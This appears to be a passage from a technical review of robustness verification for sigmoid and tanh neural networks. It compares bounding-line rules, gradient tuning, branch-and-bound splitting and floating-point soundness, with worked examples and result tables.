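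Finding the worst corner first and then choosing the best line for it at each neuron works in the sigmoid network, because the corner stays the same when the lines change. It fails in the two-neuron tanh network, where the corner can change with the lines. The true minimum of y = 2·tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂) is at x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −1.8. The best lower line at −2 is the tangent there, and the best upper line at −1.8 is the endpoint tangent. Together they give −1.08 at that corner, close to the true minimum of −0.98. But the resulting linear bound is lowest at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 1, where it is −2.31.

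None of the fixed rules does well on this network either. DeepCert's lines give −2.53, VeriNet's give −2.44 and NeWise's give −2.30. The sound pair with slopes of 0.36 and 0.5 gives −1.63, and none of the rules produces its tangent points, −1.10 and 0.88.

### When the endpoint rule is provably tightest

Zhang and colleagues call a choice of lines network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a higher minimum or a lower maximum for any output. They prove that NeWise's lines have this property when the inputs vary independently over a box and the weights meet two conditions:

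1. For each input, the first-layer weights that multiply it are either all positive or all negative.
2. Every weight in the later layers is zero or positive.

Sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, so under these conditions changing any one input moves every neuron in the same direction. All neurons therefore reach their lowest values at the same corner of the box. At that corner each pre-activation equals its lower limit l, where NeWise's lower line meets the curve, so the line adds no error at any layer. The lower bound on the output is therefore exact, and so is the upper bound, by the same argument at the opposite corner.

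The small sigmoid network fails the conditions because it has negative weights. If its three negative weights, −1, −5 and −1, become 1, 5 and 1, the output is 12·σ(x₁ + x₂). NeWise then gives the range [1.430, 10.570], which is exactly 12·σ(−2) to 12·σ(2).

The proof requires only that the lines never slope downwards, and that the lower line meets the curve at l and the upper line at u. DeepPoly's minimum-slope lines satisfy these conditions, as do horizontal lines at f(l) and f(u). On these networks, both alternatives give the same output ranges as NeWise, and so does running the network at the two opposite corners of the input box. The theorem therefore shows that NeWise is as tight as possible here, but not that its particular slopes are needed.

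A robustness proof also has to compare two scores. To argue that tighter bounds prove more, Zhang and colleagues compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of a wrong one. Exact ranges for the separate scores give the best result under that test. Backward substitution can do better by bounding the difference between the scores directly, but the subtraction usually introduces negative weights, and the theorem no longer applies when it does.

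### Results on networks with non-negative weights

Zhang and colleagues cite work that uses networks meeting these conditions for malware and spam detection, where non-negative weights help defend against attacks. In their first experiment, they trained 27 sigmoid, 30 tanh and 32 arctan networks with no negative weights. Test accuracy was about 90% on MNIST, 85% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and only 40% on CIFAR-10.

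They compared NeWise with DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier, which derives its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint. To make the comparison fair, they wrote their own Python versions of all four. They used the first 100 test images from each dataset, leaving out those that the network misclassified. The table gives the average certified radius and average time per image for six of the networks. The times were similar for all four methods. "5 × 100" means five layers of 100 neurons.

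| Network | NeWise | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid, 5 × 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0064 | 4.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 0.0312 | 0.0188 | 0.0194 | 0.0159 | 3.3 s |
| MNIST, sigmoid, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.0968 | 0.0788 | 0.0778 | 0.0699 | 5.7 s |
| MNIST, tanh, 5 × 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 4.4 s |
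| MNIST, tanh, 3 × 700 | 0.0044 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | 117 s |
| CIFAR-10, tanh, convolutional, 3 layers, 2 filters | 0.0136 | 0.0134 | 0.0134 | 0.0134 | 0.3 s |

NeWise had the largest average radius on every non-negative network, as the theorem predicts. The gain ranges from about 1% on small convolutional networks to roughly threefold on some fully connected tanh networks. The comparison left out DeepPoly and plain interval arithmetic, the two methods that should match NeWise on these networks if the verifier compares the scores separately.

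The paper's headline improvement of up to 251.28% is the increase in the standard deviation of the radii on the 3 × 700 tanh network, from 0.0008 to 0.0027, rather than a gain in the average radius. The average on that network rose by 171%, and the largest gain in any average was 208%. The standard deviation adds little information beyond the averages, because doubling every radius would also double the standard deviation. The paper nevertheless treats a larger standard deviation as a sign that a method is more sensitive to differences between images.

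### Results on networks with mixed weights

Most networks have both positive and negative weights, and on these no fixed rule came out ahead everywhere. Zhang and colleagues tested the same four methods on the 20 sigmoid networks from their earlier comparison, of which 11 were convolutional and nine fully connected. These are six of them:

| Network | NeWise | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier | Time |
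|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 50 | 0.0069 | 0.0076 | 0.0077 | 0.0065 | 0.14 s |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 0.0685 | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0665 | 154 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 | 2.5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3 layers, 2 filters | 0.0607 | 0.0579 | 0.0580 | 0.0569 | 0.17 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | 0.1191 | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.0229 | 0.0224 | 0.0223 | 0.0212 | 10 s |

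NeWise had the largest average on all 11 convolutional networks. Its average exceeded DeepCert's by 1% to 6% on ten of them and by 36% on the eight-layer one. On all nine fully connected networks, its average was 5% to 12% lower than DeepCert's. The paper's reported improvement of up to 122.22% for convolutional networks is again a change in standard deviation, this time relative to RobustVerifier, the weakest of the four on that network.

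Networks with a single hidden layer show how much a fixed rule can lose. In these networks, the neurons' intervals depend only on the inputs, so changing the lines can't change the intervals. Zhang and colleagues tuned the tangent points separately for each bound on 20 small convolutional networks with mixed weights, which raised the average radius by 15% to 71% compared with DeepCert. Their method took 0.4 to 3 seconds per image, while the fixed rules took about 0.1 seconds.

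They suggest that NeWise does better on convolutional networks because these are more likely to be monotone, meaning that each input pushes all neurons in the same direction. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. But a filter can mix positive and negative weights, so sharing it doesn't make a network monotone. The authors didn't measure how close any of the networks were to meeting the theorem's conditions, so the reason for the difference remains unknown.

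## How can the bounds be tightened for a particular network?

Under a fixed rule, a neuron's lines depend only on its interval, not on how the rest of the network uses its output. To fit the bounds to a particular network, a verifier can tune the tangent points until the output bound stops improving, or split a neuron's interval into pieces and bound the curve on each piece separately. Tuning takes less computation, so verifiers usually try it first. Splitting can remove errors that no single pair of lines avoids, but each split replaces one verification problem with two.

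### Tuning by gradient steps

The output bound depends on the slopes and intercepts of the lines, which depend on the tangent points. A verifier can therefore calculate how a small movement of each tangent point changes the bound, then move all the points in the directions that raise it, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

If a step moves a tangent point out of its sound range, the verifier clamps it, moving it back to the nearest end of the range. On a crossing interval, one end is d*, which can be read from a tangent table.

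In the earlier two-neuron network, y = 2·tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂), with x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b. The lower line for tanh(x₁) touches the curve at d₁, which can range from −2 to −0.458, and the upper line for tanh(x₂) touches it at d₂, which can range from 0.770 to 1. The search starts from the endpoint tangents, where the derivative of the bound is −2.16 with respect to d₁ and −1.93 with respect to d₂, so both points should move left. A step of 0.2 times the derivative moves d₁ to −0.890. It would move d₂ to 0.383, where the tangent is unsound, so clamping returns d₂ to 0.770.

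| Step | d₁ | d₂ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.458 | 0.770 | −2.53 |
| 1 | −0.890 | 0.770 | −1.67 |
| 2 | −1.202 | 0.770 | −1.31 |
| 3 | −1.364 | 0.770 | −1.54 |

The third step goes too far and makes the bound worse. But every row gives a valid bound because clamping kept the lines sound, so the search can stop at any step and report the best result so far. By default, auto_LiRPA saves the bounds from the best iteration instead of the last. Users can also supply a stopping rule, for example to end the search once the lowest bound passes the value required for the proof.

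The best tangent points here are −1.229 and 0.770. Their lines give

y ≥ 2·(0.291x₁ − 0.4847) − (0.582x₂ + 0.2) = 1.164b − 1.1694 ≥ −1.286.

None of the fixed rules got above −2.30 on this network.

With one hidden layer, gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor solution. For a fixed input, the lower bound on the output is a concave function of the lines' slopes. The overall bound is the minimum of these functions over all inputs, which is also concave, so any local maximum is global. Lyu and colleagues prove that deeper networks generally lack this property, so tuning from different starting points may give different bounds. If the verifier also recomputes the intervals of later layers as it tunes, the sound ranges change too, and the verifier has to update them before clamping.

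### When tighter lines help

Lyu and colleagues call one line tighter than another if it is closer to the curve at every point strictly inside the interval. They found that replacing a line with a tighter one can make the output bound worse.

Backward substitution uses [l, u] only to choose the lines. The linear expressions it then computes from those lines may allow pre-activation values outside [l, u]. A line that is closer to the curve inside the interval may be further from it outside.

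Their theorem shows that tighter lines never give a worse bound if the verifier uses the same lines for a neuron in every calculation, including the calculation of later intervals. The relaxed pre-activations then stay within their intervals, so the lines' values outside those intervals don't matter. Under the same condition, CROWN's bound is provably the best that follows from those lines. A linear programming solver given the same upper and lower line for each neuron would find the same value, but more slowly.

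Another of their theorems needs no such condition. If the slope stays the same, raising a lower line or lowering an upper line toward the curve can't loosen the bounds, because the shifted line is closer to the curve at every input. A search can therefore ignore lines that don't touch the curve.

Neither theorem helps to choose between two sound tangents on the same side of the curve. Such tangents always cross between their tangent points, so neither is tighter everywhere. This is also why the smallest-area lines could perform worse than NeWise's lines without contradicting the theorem. They are closer to the curve than NeWise's lines in one part of the interval and further from it in another.

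### Fastened CROWN

Lyu and colleagues' verifier, FROWN (Fastened CROWN), drops the consistency condition. It tunes a separate set of lines for each lower and upper limit it computes, because a line that gives a tight bound for one neuron in the next layer may not do so for another. It searches for these lines by projected gradient descent, the usual name for the clamping method above.

It was compared with a linear programming solver that could use up to three fixed lines on each side of a sigmoid. Both ran on a single processor. The sensor networks diagnose faults in electric motors. The radii are averages for the ℓ∞ norm.

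| Sigmoid network | CROWN | FROWN | Solver | FROWN time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, 4 layers of 20 | 0.1019 | 0.1418 | 0.1388 | 0.7 s | 2.1 s |
| Sensor, 8 layers of 20 | 0.0858 | 0.1618 | 0.1626 | 4.2 s | 32 s |
| Sensor, 12 layers of 20 | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 | 8.7 s | 153 s |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 0.0177 | 13 s | 1,319 s |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 0.0131 | 0.0166 | 0.0153 | 45 s | 1,860 s |

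One well-placed line on each side did better than several fixed ones in four of the five rows, and about as well in the other. Small differences in these figures may be noise, though. On the 5 × 100 network, the solver's average ℓ₂ radius was 0.249 against CROWN's 0.323, even though adding lines shouldn't make a bound worse. The authors suggest that the solver may not have converged, or that the random choice of samples affected the averages.

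Tuning each neuron's bounding lines separately takes too long on wide networks. For the CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Lyu and colleagues tuned the lines for groups of neurons together, which was faster but gave somewhat looser bounds.

### α-CROWN

α-CROWN, published in 2021, began with ReLU. On an interval that crosses zero, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound for ReLU, so α-CROWN treats α as a variable, improves it by gradient steps and clamps it to that range. For sigmoid and tanh, the variable is the tangent point, as in FROWN.

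Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compare the same family of verifiers with and without this tuning on four sigmoid and four tanh networks for MNIST, using 100 test images per network. Tuning raised the number of verified images from 230 to 289 out of 400 on the sigmoid networks, and from 141 to 264 out of 400 on the tanh networks. The largest gain was on a tanh network with six layers of 200 neurons, from 24 images to 72.

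Which fixed rule works better also varies among these networks. DeepPoly's lines verified 38 images and CROWN's 18 on the tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, but CROWN's verified 55 and DeepPoly's 16 on the convolutional tanh network. Tuned lines did better than both on every network in the comparison.

### Slopes as the variables

Chevalier and colleagues tune the slope of each line instead of its tangent point. Their method, α-sig, computes the intercept directly from the slope s. If c is the positive point where sigmoid has slope s, the upper line has intercept σ(c) − s·c and the lower line has intercept 1 − σ(c) + s·c. Gradients can pass through this calculation, so the slope is the only variable to optimize for each line.

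α-sig keeps the lines sound by clipping each slope after every step to the range that the sound tangent points allow. It also checks at every step whether to use each neuron's upper or lower line, because changing the slopes can reverse the sign of a coefficient in an earlier layer.

The printed test for using the chord as the upper line has an error that matters for reimplementation. It compares u − σ′(u)·(u − l) with l. The first quantity is always larger, because the slope of sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the test would never select the chord. The correct test compares σ(u) − σ′(u)·(u − l) with σ(l). The search for the steepest allowed slope repeatedly replaces the curve with a parabola and solves for the tangent exactly. This converges quickly, but the paper doesn't prove that the slope it finds never exceeds the true limit, and even a slight excess allows an unsound line.

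The tests of α-sig used randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons each. Each input ranged over [−1, 1], and the task was to find a lower bound on the sum of the outputs. Both α-sig and α-CROWN ran for 300 steps. When all the networks had weights drawn from the same distribution, α-sig's bounds were 0.1% to 1.3% better than α-CROWN's in every network with at least 50 neurons per layer. Results on smaller networks ranged from 33% worse to 28% better.

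Such small differences are expected, because tuning slopes and tuning tangent points search almost the same set of lines. The intervals probably explain more of the difference. α-sig computed its intervals with plain interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose, while α-CROWN used tighter ones. In a second set of tests, where the weights became smaller from one network to the next, α-CROWN's bounds were better on many of the smaller networks, by up to 32%. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to its intervals.

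The speed difference is much larger:

| Neurons per layer | α-CROWN | α-sig |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.4 s | 0.10 s |
| 100 | 37.9 s | 0.40 s |
| 1,000 | 82.9 s | 9.98 s |

α-CROWN took almost the same time with 5 neurons per layer as with 100, so most of its time on small networks must be overhead unrelated to their size. The factor of 8 on the largest networks is a better guide than the factor of 360 on the smallest. Even that compares two whole programs, written in different languages and computing different intervals, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

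### Two settings for the whole network

König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, tune far fewer numbers. Every upper tangent point starts at the same value, between 0.01 and 2. If a line is unsound, the method repeatedly multiplies its tangent point by a shared factor between 1.01 and 3 until the line is sound. Lower lines work the same way on the negative side. The program SMAC chooses the starting values and factors. After each trial, it records the output bound and uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next setting. SMAC was allowed 150 trials for each image.

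Soundness depends on the test that ends the multiplication. As described in the paper, the test compares the line with the curve at the tangent point, but the two always meet there, so this would never reject a line. On a crossing interval, the program has to compare them at the far end, which is l for an upper line. The printed range for the lower lines' factor, −1.01 to −3, also looks like a mistake, because a negative factor would make a negative tangent point positive.

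When l ≥ 0, any positive tangent point is sound, so the multiplication never starts and all such neurons get the same tangent point. That point may lie outside a neuron's interval, in which case another tangent would be tighter. This probably explains why the method's tangent points were much more concentrated around one value than CROWN's.

The tests covered four networks, three with sigmoid and one with tanh, at four values of ε each, with 100 images per test. The average output bound improved by 25% across the 16 tests, but one test accounts for much of this. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5. The reported improvement for that test is 184% because the change was divided by the new value. Dividing by the old value gives 65%. Without that test, the average reported improvement is 14%.

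Most of these improvements didn't lead to a proof, because a higher bound completes a proof only if it passes zero. The number of verified cases rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. The tanh baseline had no tuning, but the sigmoid baseline already included α-CROWN's gradient tuning, so the gains on the sigmoid networks suggest that gradient steps can stop well short of the best lines. The paper gives no running times, but 150 trials must take far longer than a single pass because each trial bounds the whole network again.

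### Splitting an interval

In the earlier example where the margin is y + 1.2, the network is robust, but even the best choice of tangent points gives a lower bound of only −0.086 on the margin. To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to change the intervals.

The verifier can split the interval of x₂ at a point p and treat [−2, p] and [p, 1] as separate cases. Every possible x₂ is in at least one of them, so the property holds if the verifier can prove it in both. Each case has a narrower interval, so its bounding lines are closer to the curve.

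Cut x₂ at 0. In the left case, x₂ lies in [−2, 0], where the chord 0.482x is the upper line. Tuning the lower line for tanh(x₁) gives 0.241x − 0.5488, and the substitution becomes

y ≥ 0.482x₁ − 0.482x₂ − 1.0976 = 0.964b − 1.0976 ≥ −1.194.

In the right case, x₂ lies in [0, 1], where the tangent at zero is a sound upper line. The substitution that gave a false proof at the start, when x₂ could be negative, is therefore valid here and gives y ≥ −0.74. The margin is at least 0.006 in the left case and 0.46 in the right, so the network is robust.

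The choice of cut affects the bounds. The table gives the total area between tanh and its bounds when the bounding lines are midpoint tangents (or the nearest sound ones). It also gives the lower bound on y after tuning, taken from the worse of the two cases.

| Cut of x₂ at | Area of left piece | Area of right piece | Total area | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cut | – | – | 1.111 | −1.286 |
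| 0 | 0.559 | 0.081 | 0.640 | −1.194 |
| −0.5 | 0.203 | 0.143 | 0.346 | −1.082 |
| −0.87 | 0.068 | 0.180 | 0.248 | −1.024 |

Cutting [−2, 1] at −0.87 gives nearly the smallest total area and almost closes the gap to the true minimum of −0.98. A cut at 0 divides the S-shaped curve into pieces that each bend only one way, but it leaves the negative side, where most of the looseness is, in one long piece.

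The choice of neuron to cut matters even more. If the verifier cuts x₁ at 0 and leaves the interval of x₂ unchanged, the left case still has a bound of −1.286. The best lower line for tanh(x₁) touches the curve at −1.229, and that line was available without the cut. The remaining error comes from tanh(x₂).

For ReLU, a cut at 0 removes the error completely, because the function is a straight line on each side. Sigmoid and tanh stay curved on every piece, so some error always remains. Cutting a narrow interval in half reduces the total area between the bounds to about a quarter. But cutting k different neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases, so cutting every neuron is impractical.

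### How GenBaB chooses its cuts

Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, applies this idea, known as branch and bound, to any network that a linear-bound verifier can handle. It first tries to prove the property with tuned lines alone. If that fails, it works through a list of cases:

1. Take a case from the list, choose a neuron and a cut point, and divide the case in two.
2. Compute a new output bound for each half, adding the condition that the neuron's pre-activation lies on the correct side of the cut.
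3. Discard each half whose bound is positive and put the others back on the list.

The proof succeeds when the list is empty. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once. To save time, GenBaB leaves the other neurons' intervals unchanged after a cut.

Computing the exact effect of cutting each neuron would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. During the first proof attempt, it saves linear bounds on every pre-activation in terms of the network's inputs. To score a possible cut, it draws new lines only for the functions that directly use that neuron's value, then substitutes the saved bounds to reach the inputs in one step instead of layer by layer. A poor estimate can lead to an unhelpful cut and waste time, but it can't lead to a false proof, because step 2 still computes a proper bound for each half.

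GenBaB takes the cut points from a lookup table that it builds beforehand. For each pair of endpoints between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, it tries possible cut points and stores the one that gives the smallest total area. The table takes up 4 megabytes. Building it on the graphics card used in the paper took 49 seconds for sigmoid and 55 seconds for tanh, and it can then be reused for any number of images.

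During the proof, GenBaB uses the cut point stored for the closest pair of endpoints. Any cut point inside the interval is safe because the two pieces together cover the interval, so the lookup doesn't need the careful rounding that a tangent table does. A poor cut point only makes the bounds looser. If the stored point falls outside the interval, GenBaB cuts at the midpoint instead.

### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

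In their 2024 tests, Shi and colleagues allowed up to 300 seconds of splitting per image. The first table gives the number of verified images out of 100 for the MNIST networks. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can exceed that number.

| MNIST network | ε | CROWN's fixed lines | Tuned lines | Tuned lines and splitting | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
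| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Across all eight networks, tuning verified 182 more images and splitting verified another 32, which left 181 undecided. On two of the networks, splitting verified no more images. The paper suggests that the bounds on the remaining images were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because these two networks had no robustness training.

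The limit in the last column also revealed a probable error in another verifier, Marabou. Its developers reported verifying 96 images on the nine-layer sigmoid network, but attacks find counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so at most 92 can be robust. If both groups tested the same images with the same ε, at least four of the reported proofs must be wrong.

Splitting helped more on CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training. Using an ε of 1/255, Shi and colleagues removed every image that CROWN's fixed lines could verify or that an attack could break, then kept up to 100 of the rest for each network. "Simple splitting" always cuts in the middle and chooses neurons with a rule adapted from ReLU verifiers.

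| CIFAR-10 network | Tuned lines | Simple splitting | With GenBaB's choice of neuron | With its table of cut points as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Nearly all of the improvement over simple splitting comes from choosing better neurons. For sigmoid and tanh, the table of cut points never adds more than one image, so a cut in the middle is almost as good. This agrees with the two-neuron example, where the middle cut at −0.5 gives most of the gain. The table is more useful for GELU, where it raised the count on a 4 × 100 network from 74 to 82.

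Splitting still helped at larger perturbations, raising the number of verified images at ε = 8/255 from 16 to 37 on the 4 × 100 sigmoid network and from 11 to 19 on the tanh one. Gains were smaller on LSTMs, recurrent networks that multiply sigmoid and tanh outputs together. On one trained on MNIST, the count rose from 82 to 84.

GenBaB became part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP again in 2024. The competition covers many kinds of networks, so the overall result isn't specific to S-shaped functions, but one 2023 benchmark combines sigmoid with ReLU, sine and multiplication. In that benchmark, a network produces a plan for running a set of power plants, and the verifier must prove that the plan meets physical limits such as the balance between supply and demand. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 cases. Of the other 22, α,β-CROWN proved 16 without splitting, 21 when it split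 only ReLU neurons, chosen using GenBaB's estimates, and all 22 when it could split any of the nonlinear operations. In July 2026, auto_LiRPA's documentation listed both α-CROWN and GenBaB among its supported algorithms.

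## Can rounding errors make the bounds wrong?

The proofs so far use exact real numbers, but a verifier computes with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make its lines unsound even when the rule behind them is sound. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues say that their rules are sound in real arithmetic but unsound on a computer unless the program accounts for rounding.

Chords and tangents touch the curve, so the gap at the point of contact is zero and any rounding error in the wrong direction puts the line on the wrong side. These errors are small, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are only 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 64-bit numbers, the spacing there is about 10⁻¹⁶.

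The upper line in the worked example, 0.582x + 0.200 for tanh on [−2, 1], happens to avoid the problem because its intercept was rounded up to three decimals. This left a gap of at least 0.000028 above the curve, over 400 times the 32-bit spacing, but a program that keeps all its digits has no such gap.

### A chord in 32-bit arithmetic

One example is tanh on the interval from l = −1 − 2⁻²⁰ to u = −1, which is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ wide. Both endpoints are exact 32-bit numbers. The curve is convex here, so the upper line is the chord. The example assumes that the computer returns the 32-bit number closest to the true value of tanh at each endpoint.

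| x | Exact tanh(x) | 32-bit tanh(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 − 2⁻²⁰ | −0.7615945565 | −0.7615945339 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ too high |
| −1 | −0.7615941560 | −0.7615941763 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ too low |

The exact values differ by 4.01 × 10⁻⁷ and the computed ones by 3.58 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the computed difference by the width gives a slope of 0.375 instead of 0.420. The subtraction is exact, but it cancels the leading digits that the two values share, so the rounding errors in those values make up much of the difference.

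The computed chord starts above the curve at l, crosses it about halfway along and ends 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ below it at u, so it is not a sound upper line. In general, rounding the two tanh values can change the slope by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ / (u − l). This change is harmless on an interval of width 1 but reaches 0.06 on one of width 10⁻⁶. Narrow intervals arise when ε is small or when a verifier has split an interval many times.

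Sigmoid has this problem near zero, where tanh mostly avoids it. At zero, tanh is 0 and sigmoid is 0.5, and floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced around 0 than around 0.5. On the interval from −1.43 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.43 × 10⁻⁷, correctly rounded 32-bit values give sigmoid a chord slope of about 0.31, although its slope never exceeds 0.25. The formula for the parallel tangent then takes the square root of a negative number. The identity tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1 converts exact bounds for one function into exact bounds for the other, but rounding errors don't convert the same way.

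### Large inputs and slopes of zero

The exact value of tanh is always below 1, but it rounds to 1 for inputs above about 9.01 in 32-bit arithmetic and above about 19.06 in 64-bit arithmetic. On [10, 12], 32-bit arithmetic therefore gives 1 at both endpoints, and the chord, which should be a lower bound, becomes the constant 1. This is 4 × 10⁻⁹ above the true curve at x = 10.

The computed slope becomes inaccurate before tanh rounds to 1, because the usual formula, 1 − tanh², subtracts two nearly equal numbers. At x = 8 the formula gives 4.77 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, 6% more than the true slope. Once tanh has rounded to 1, the computed slope is exactly 0.

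A slope of 0 can break the calculation. CROWN writes each line as α·(x + β), where α is the slope, so finding β means dividing by α. Multiplying by α again cancels most of the resulting error when α is small, but when α is 0, β is infinite and α·β becomes 0 × ∞, which gives NaN ("not a number"). In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues recommend computing the intercept α·β directly when α is close to 0, as f(d) − α·d for a tangent at d.

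Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so a program that accepts a proof only if the lower bound is greater than 0 will correctly reject NaN. But a program that rejects a proof if the bound is at most 0, and accepts it otherwise, will report the network as verified when the bound is NaN.

### Library functions and close comparisons

The examples above assumed that the computer returns the closest possible value of tanh, which isn't guaranteed. TorchLean is a system for machine-checked proofs about neural networks. Its *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* points out that the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic doesn't standardise the library versions of functions such as exp and log. Switching the processor to round upwards or downwards controls the rounding of addition and multiplication, but doesn't limit the error in a library's tanh.

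Rounding can also change the outcome of a test. In the bisection search for tanh with u = 1, the remaining gap is about 10⁻⁷ after about 23 halvings, and in 32-bit arithmetic every further test depends on the last digit. The search may then return a point on the unsafe side. To prevent this, the search can accept a point as safe only if the line clears the curve by more than the possible rounding error.

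Rounding errors in the slope test that chooses between a chord and a tangent do less harm on wide intervals. If the chord's slope exceeds f′(u) by a tiny amount η, the chord dips below the curve near u by only about η² / (2|f″(u)|). For tanh at u = 1 and η = 10⁻⁷, the dip is less than 10⁻¹⁴.

### Interval coefficients

In DeepZ, Singh and colleagues guard against rounding errors by replacing the slope λ and the constants μ₁ and μ₂ with intervals that contain their true values. They round the lower end of each interval towards −∞ and the upper end towards +∞.

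Rounding a lower line's slope down can push the line above the curve, so the rounded line has to be checked at both ends of the interval. For tanh on [−2, 1], the minimum-slope rule gives the lower line 0.07065x − 0.82273. With only three decimals, rounding the slope down to 0.070 lowers the line where x is positive but raises it where x is negative. If the intercept is rounded to the nearest value, −0.823, the line is at −0.963 when x = −2, above the curve at −0.964.

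The interval version works as follows:

1. Enclose the slope in [0.070, 0.071] and tanh(−2) in [−0.965, −0.964].
2. Compute the intercept, tanh(−2) + 2λ, from the ends that make it smallest and largest. This gives [−0.825, −0.822].
3. To find a lower bound at a given x, choose the worst slope and the worst intercept. At x = −2 these are 0.071 and −0.825, which give −0.967.

The result is 0.003 below the curve, so it is sound but slightly loose. With 32-bit numbers, the loss of tightness is usually thousands of times smaller.

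DeepZ also adds error terms because the network may add numbers in a different order than the verifier assumed. On a computer, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in their last digits.

Interval coefficients also affect backward substitution in DeepPoly. If a coefficient's interval contains both positive and negative numbers, it is unclear whether the upper or lower line is the right one, so DeepPoly uses the variable's numerical limits for that term instead. This happens when two terms should cancel exactly, as in 0.482a − 0.482a in the split version of the two-neuron example, but rounding leaves an interval such as [−10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷]. Because such a coefficient is tiny, using the numerical limits loosens the bounds very little.

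Even with these precautions, DeepZ verified the same share of images as Fast-Lin on a small MNIST network and was up to 2.5 times faster. Fast-Lin is a ReLU-only method that CROWN generalises, and Singh and colleagues describe it as unsound in floating-point arithmetic. The speed difference doesn't show how much time interval coefficients add, because the two programs also differ in their algorithms and code.

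### Falling back to constant bounds

Singh and colleagues report that, even with interval coefficients, an upper chord drawn from the point at l can cross the curve before u, and that this happens frequently for smaller perturbations. The chord on [−1 − 2⁻²⁰, −1] fails this way.

DeepPoly detects such cases and replaces the lines with the constant bounds f(l) and f(u), rounded down and up respectively. In the example, the constants are −0.7615945935 and −0.7615941167. Because tanh is increasing, these bounds are sound regardless of any error in the computed slope.

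The constant bounds here are only 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the loss at the output is less than 10⁻⁶ even with an output weight of 2. Constant bounds are a poor choice on wide intervals. Narrow intervals usually come from a small ε, and the correct class's lead at the original image doesn't shrink with ε, so a small loss at each neuron is unlikely to prevent the proof.

The fallback still needs reliable values for f(l) and f(u). DeepPoly's formulas assume that the program can round tanh and sigmoid in a chosen direction, so an implementation needs a function library with a known maximum error.

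### Safety margins and repaired intercepts

A simpler remedy is to raise every upper line and lower every lower line by a small amount. In 32-bit arithmetic, a margin of 10⁻⁶ is about 17 times the spacing of numbers just below 1. In the two-neuron network, where the weights are 2 and −1, this margin would lower the bound on y by only 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The margin is a guess unless someone has bounded the errors it must cover, including the error of the library's tanh. It also covers only errors in the lines, not those from backward substitution, which adds up thousands of products. In the worst case, summing 2,048 products in 32-bit arithmetic causes an error of about 0.01% of their combined absolute size. When that size is near 1, the error is over 100 times the margin.

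For the lines themselves, there is a more precise repair. Accept whatever slope s the program has found, even if it is slightly wrong, and compute the intercept that makes this slope sound. For an upper line on tanh with 0 < s ≤ 1, the intercept must be at least as large as each of these values:

- f(l) − s·l
- f(u) − s·u
- √(1 − s) − s·artanh(√(1 − s))

The first two keep the line above the curve at the ends of the interval, and the third is the intercept of the upper tangent with slope s. If the tangent point is outside the interval, including the third can loosen the bound but can't make it unsound.

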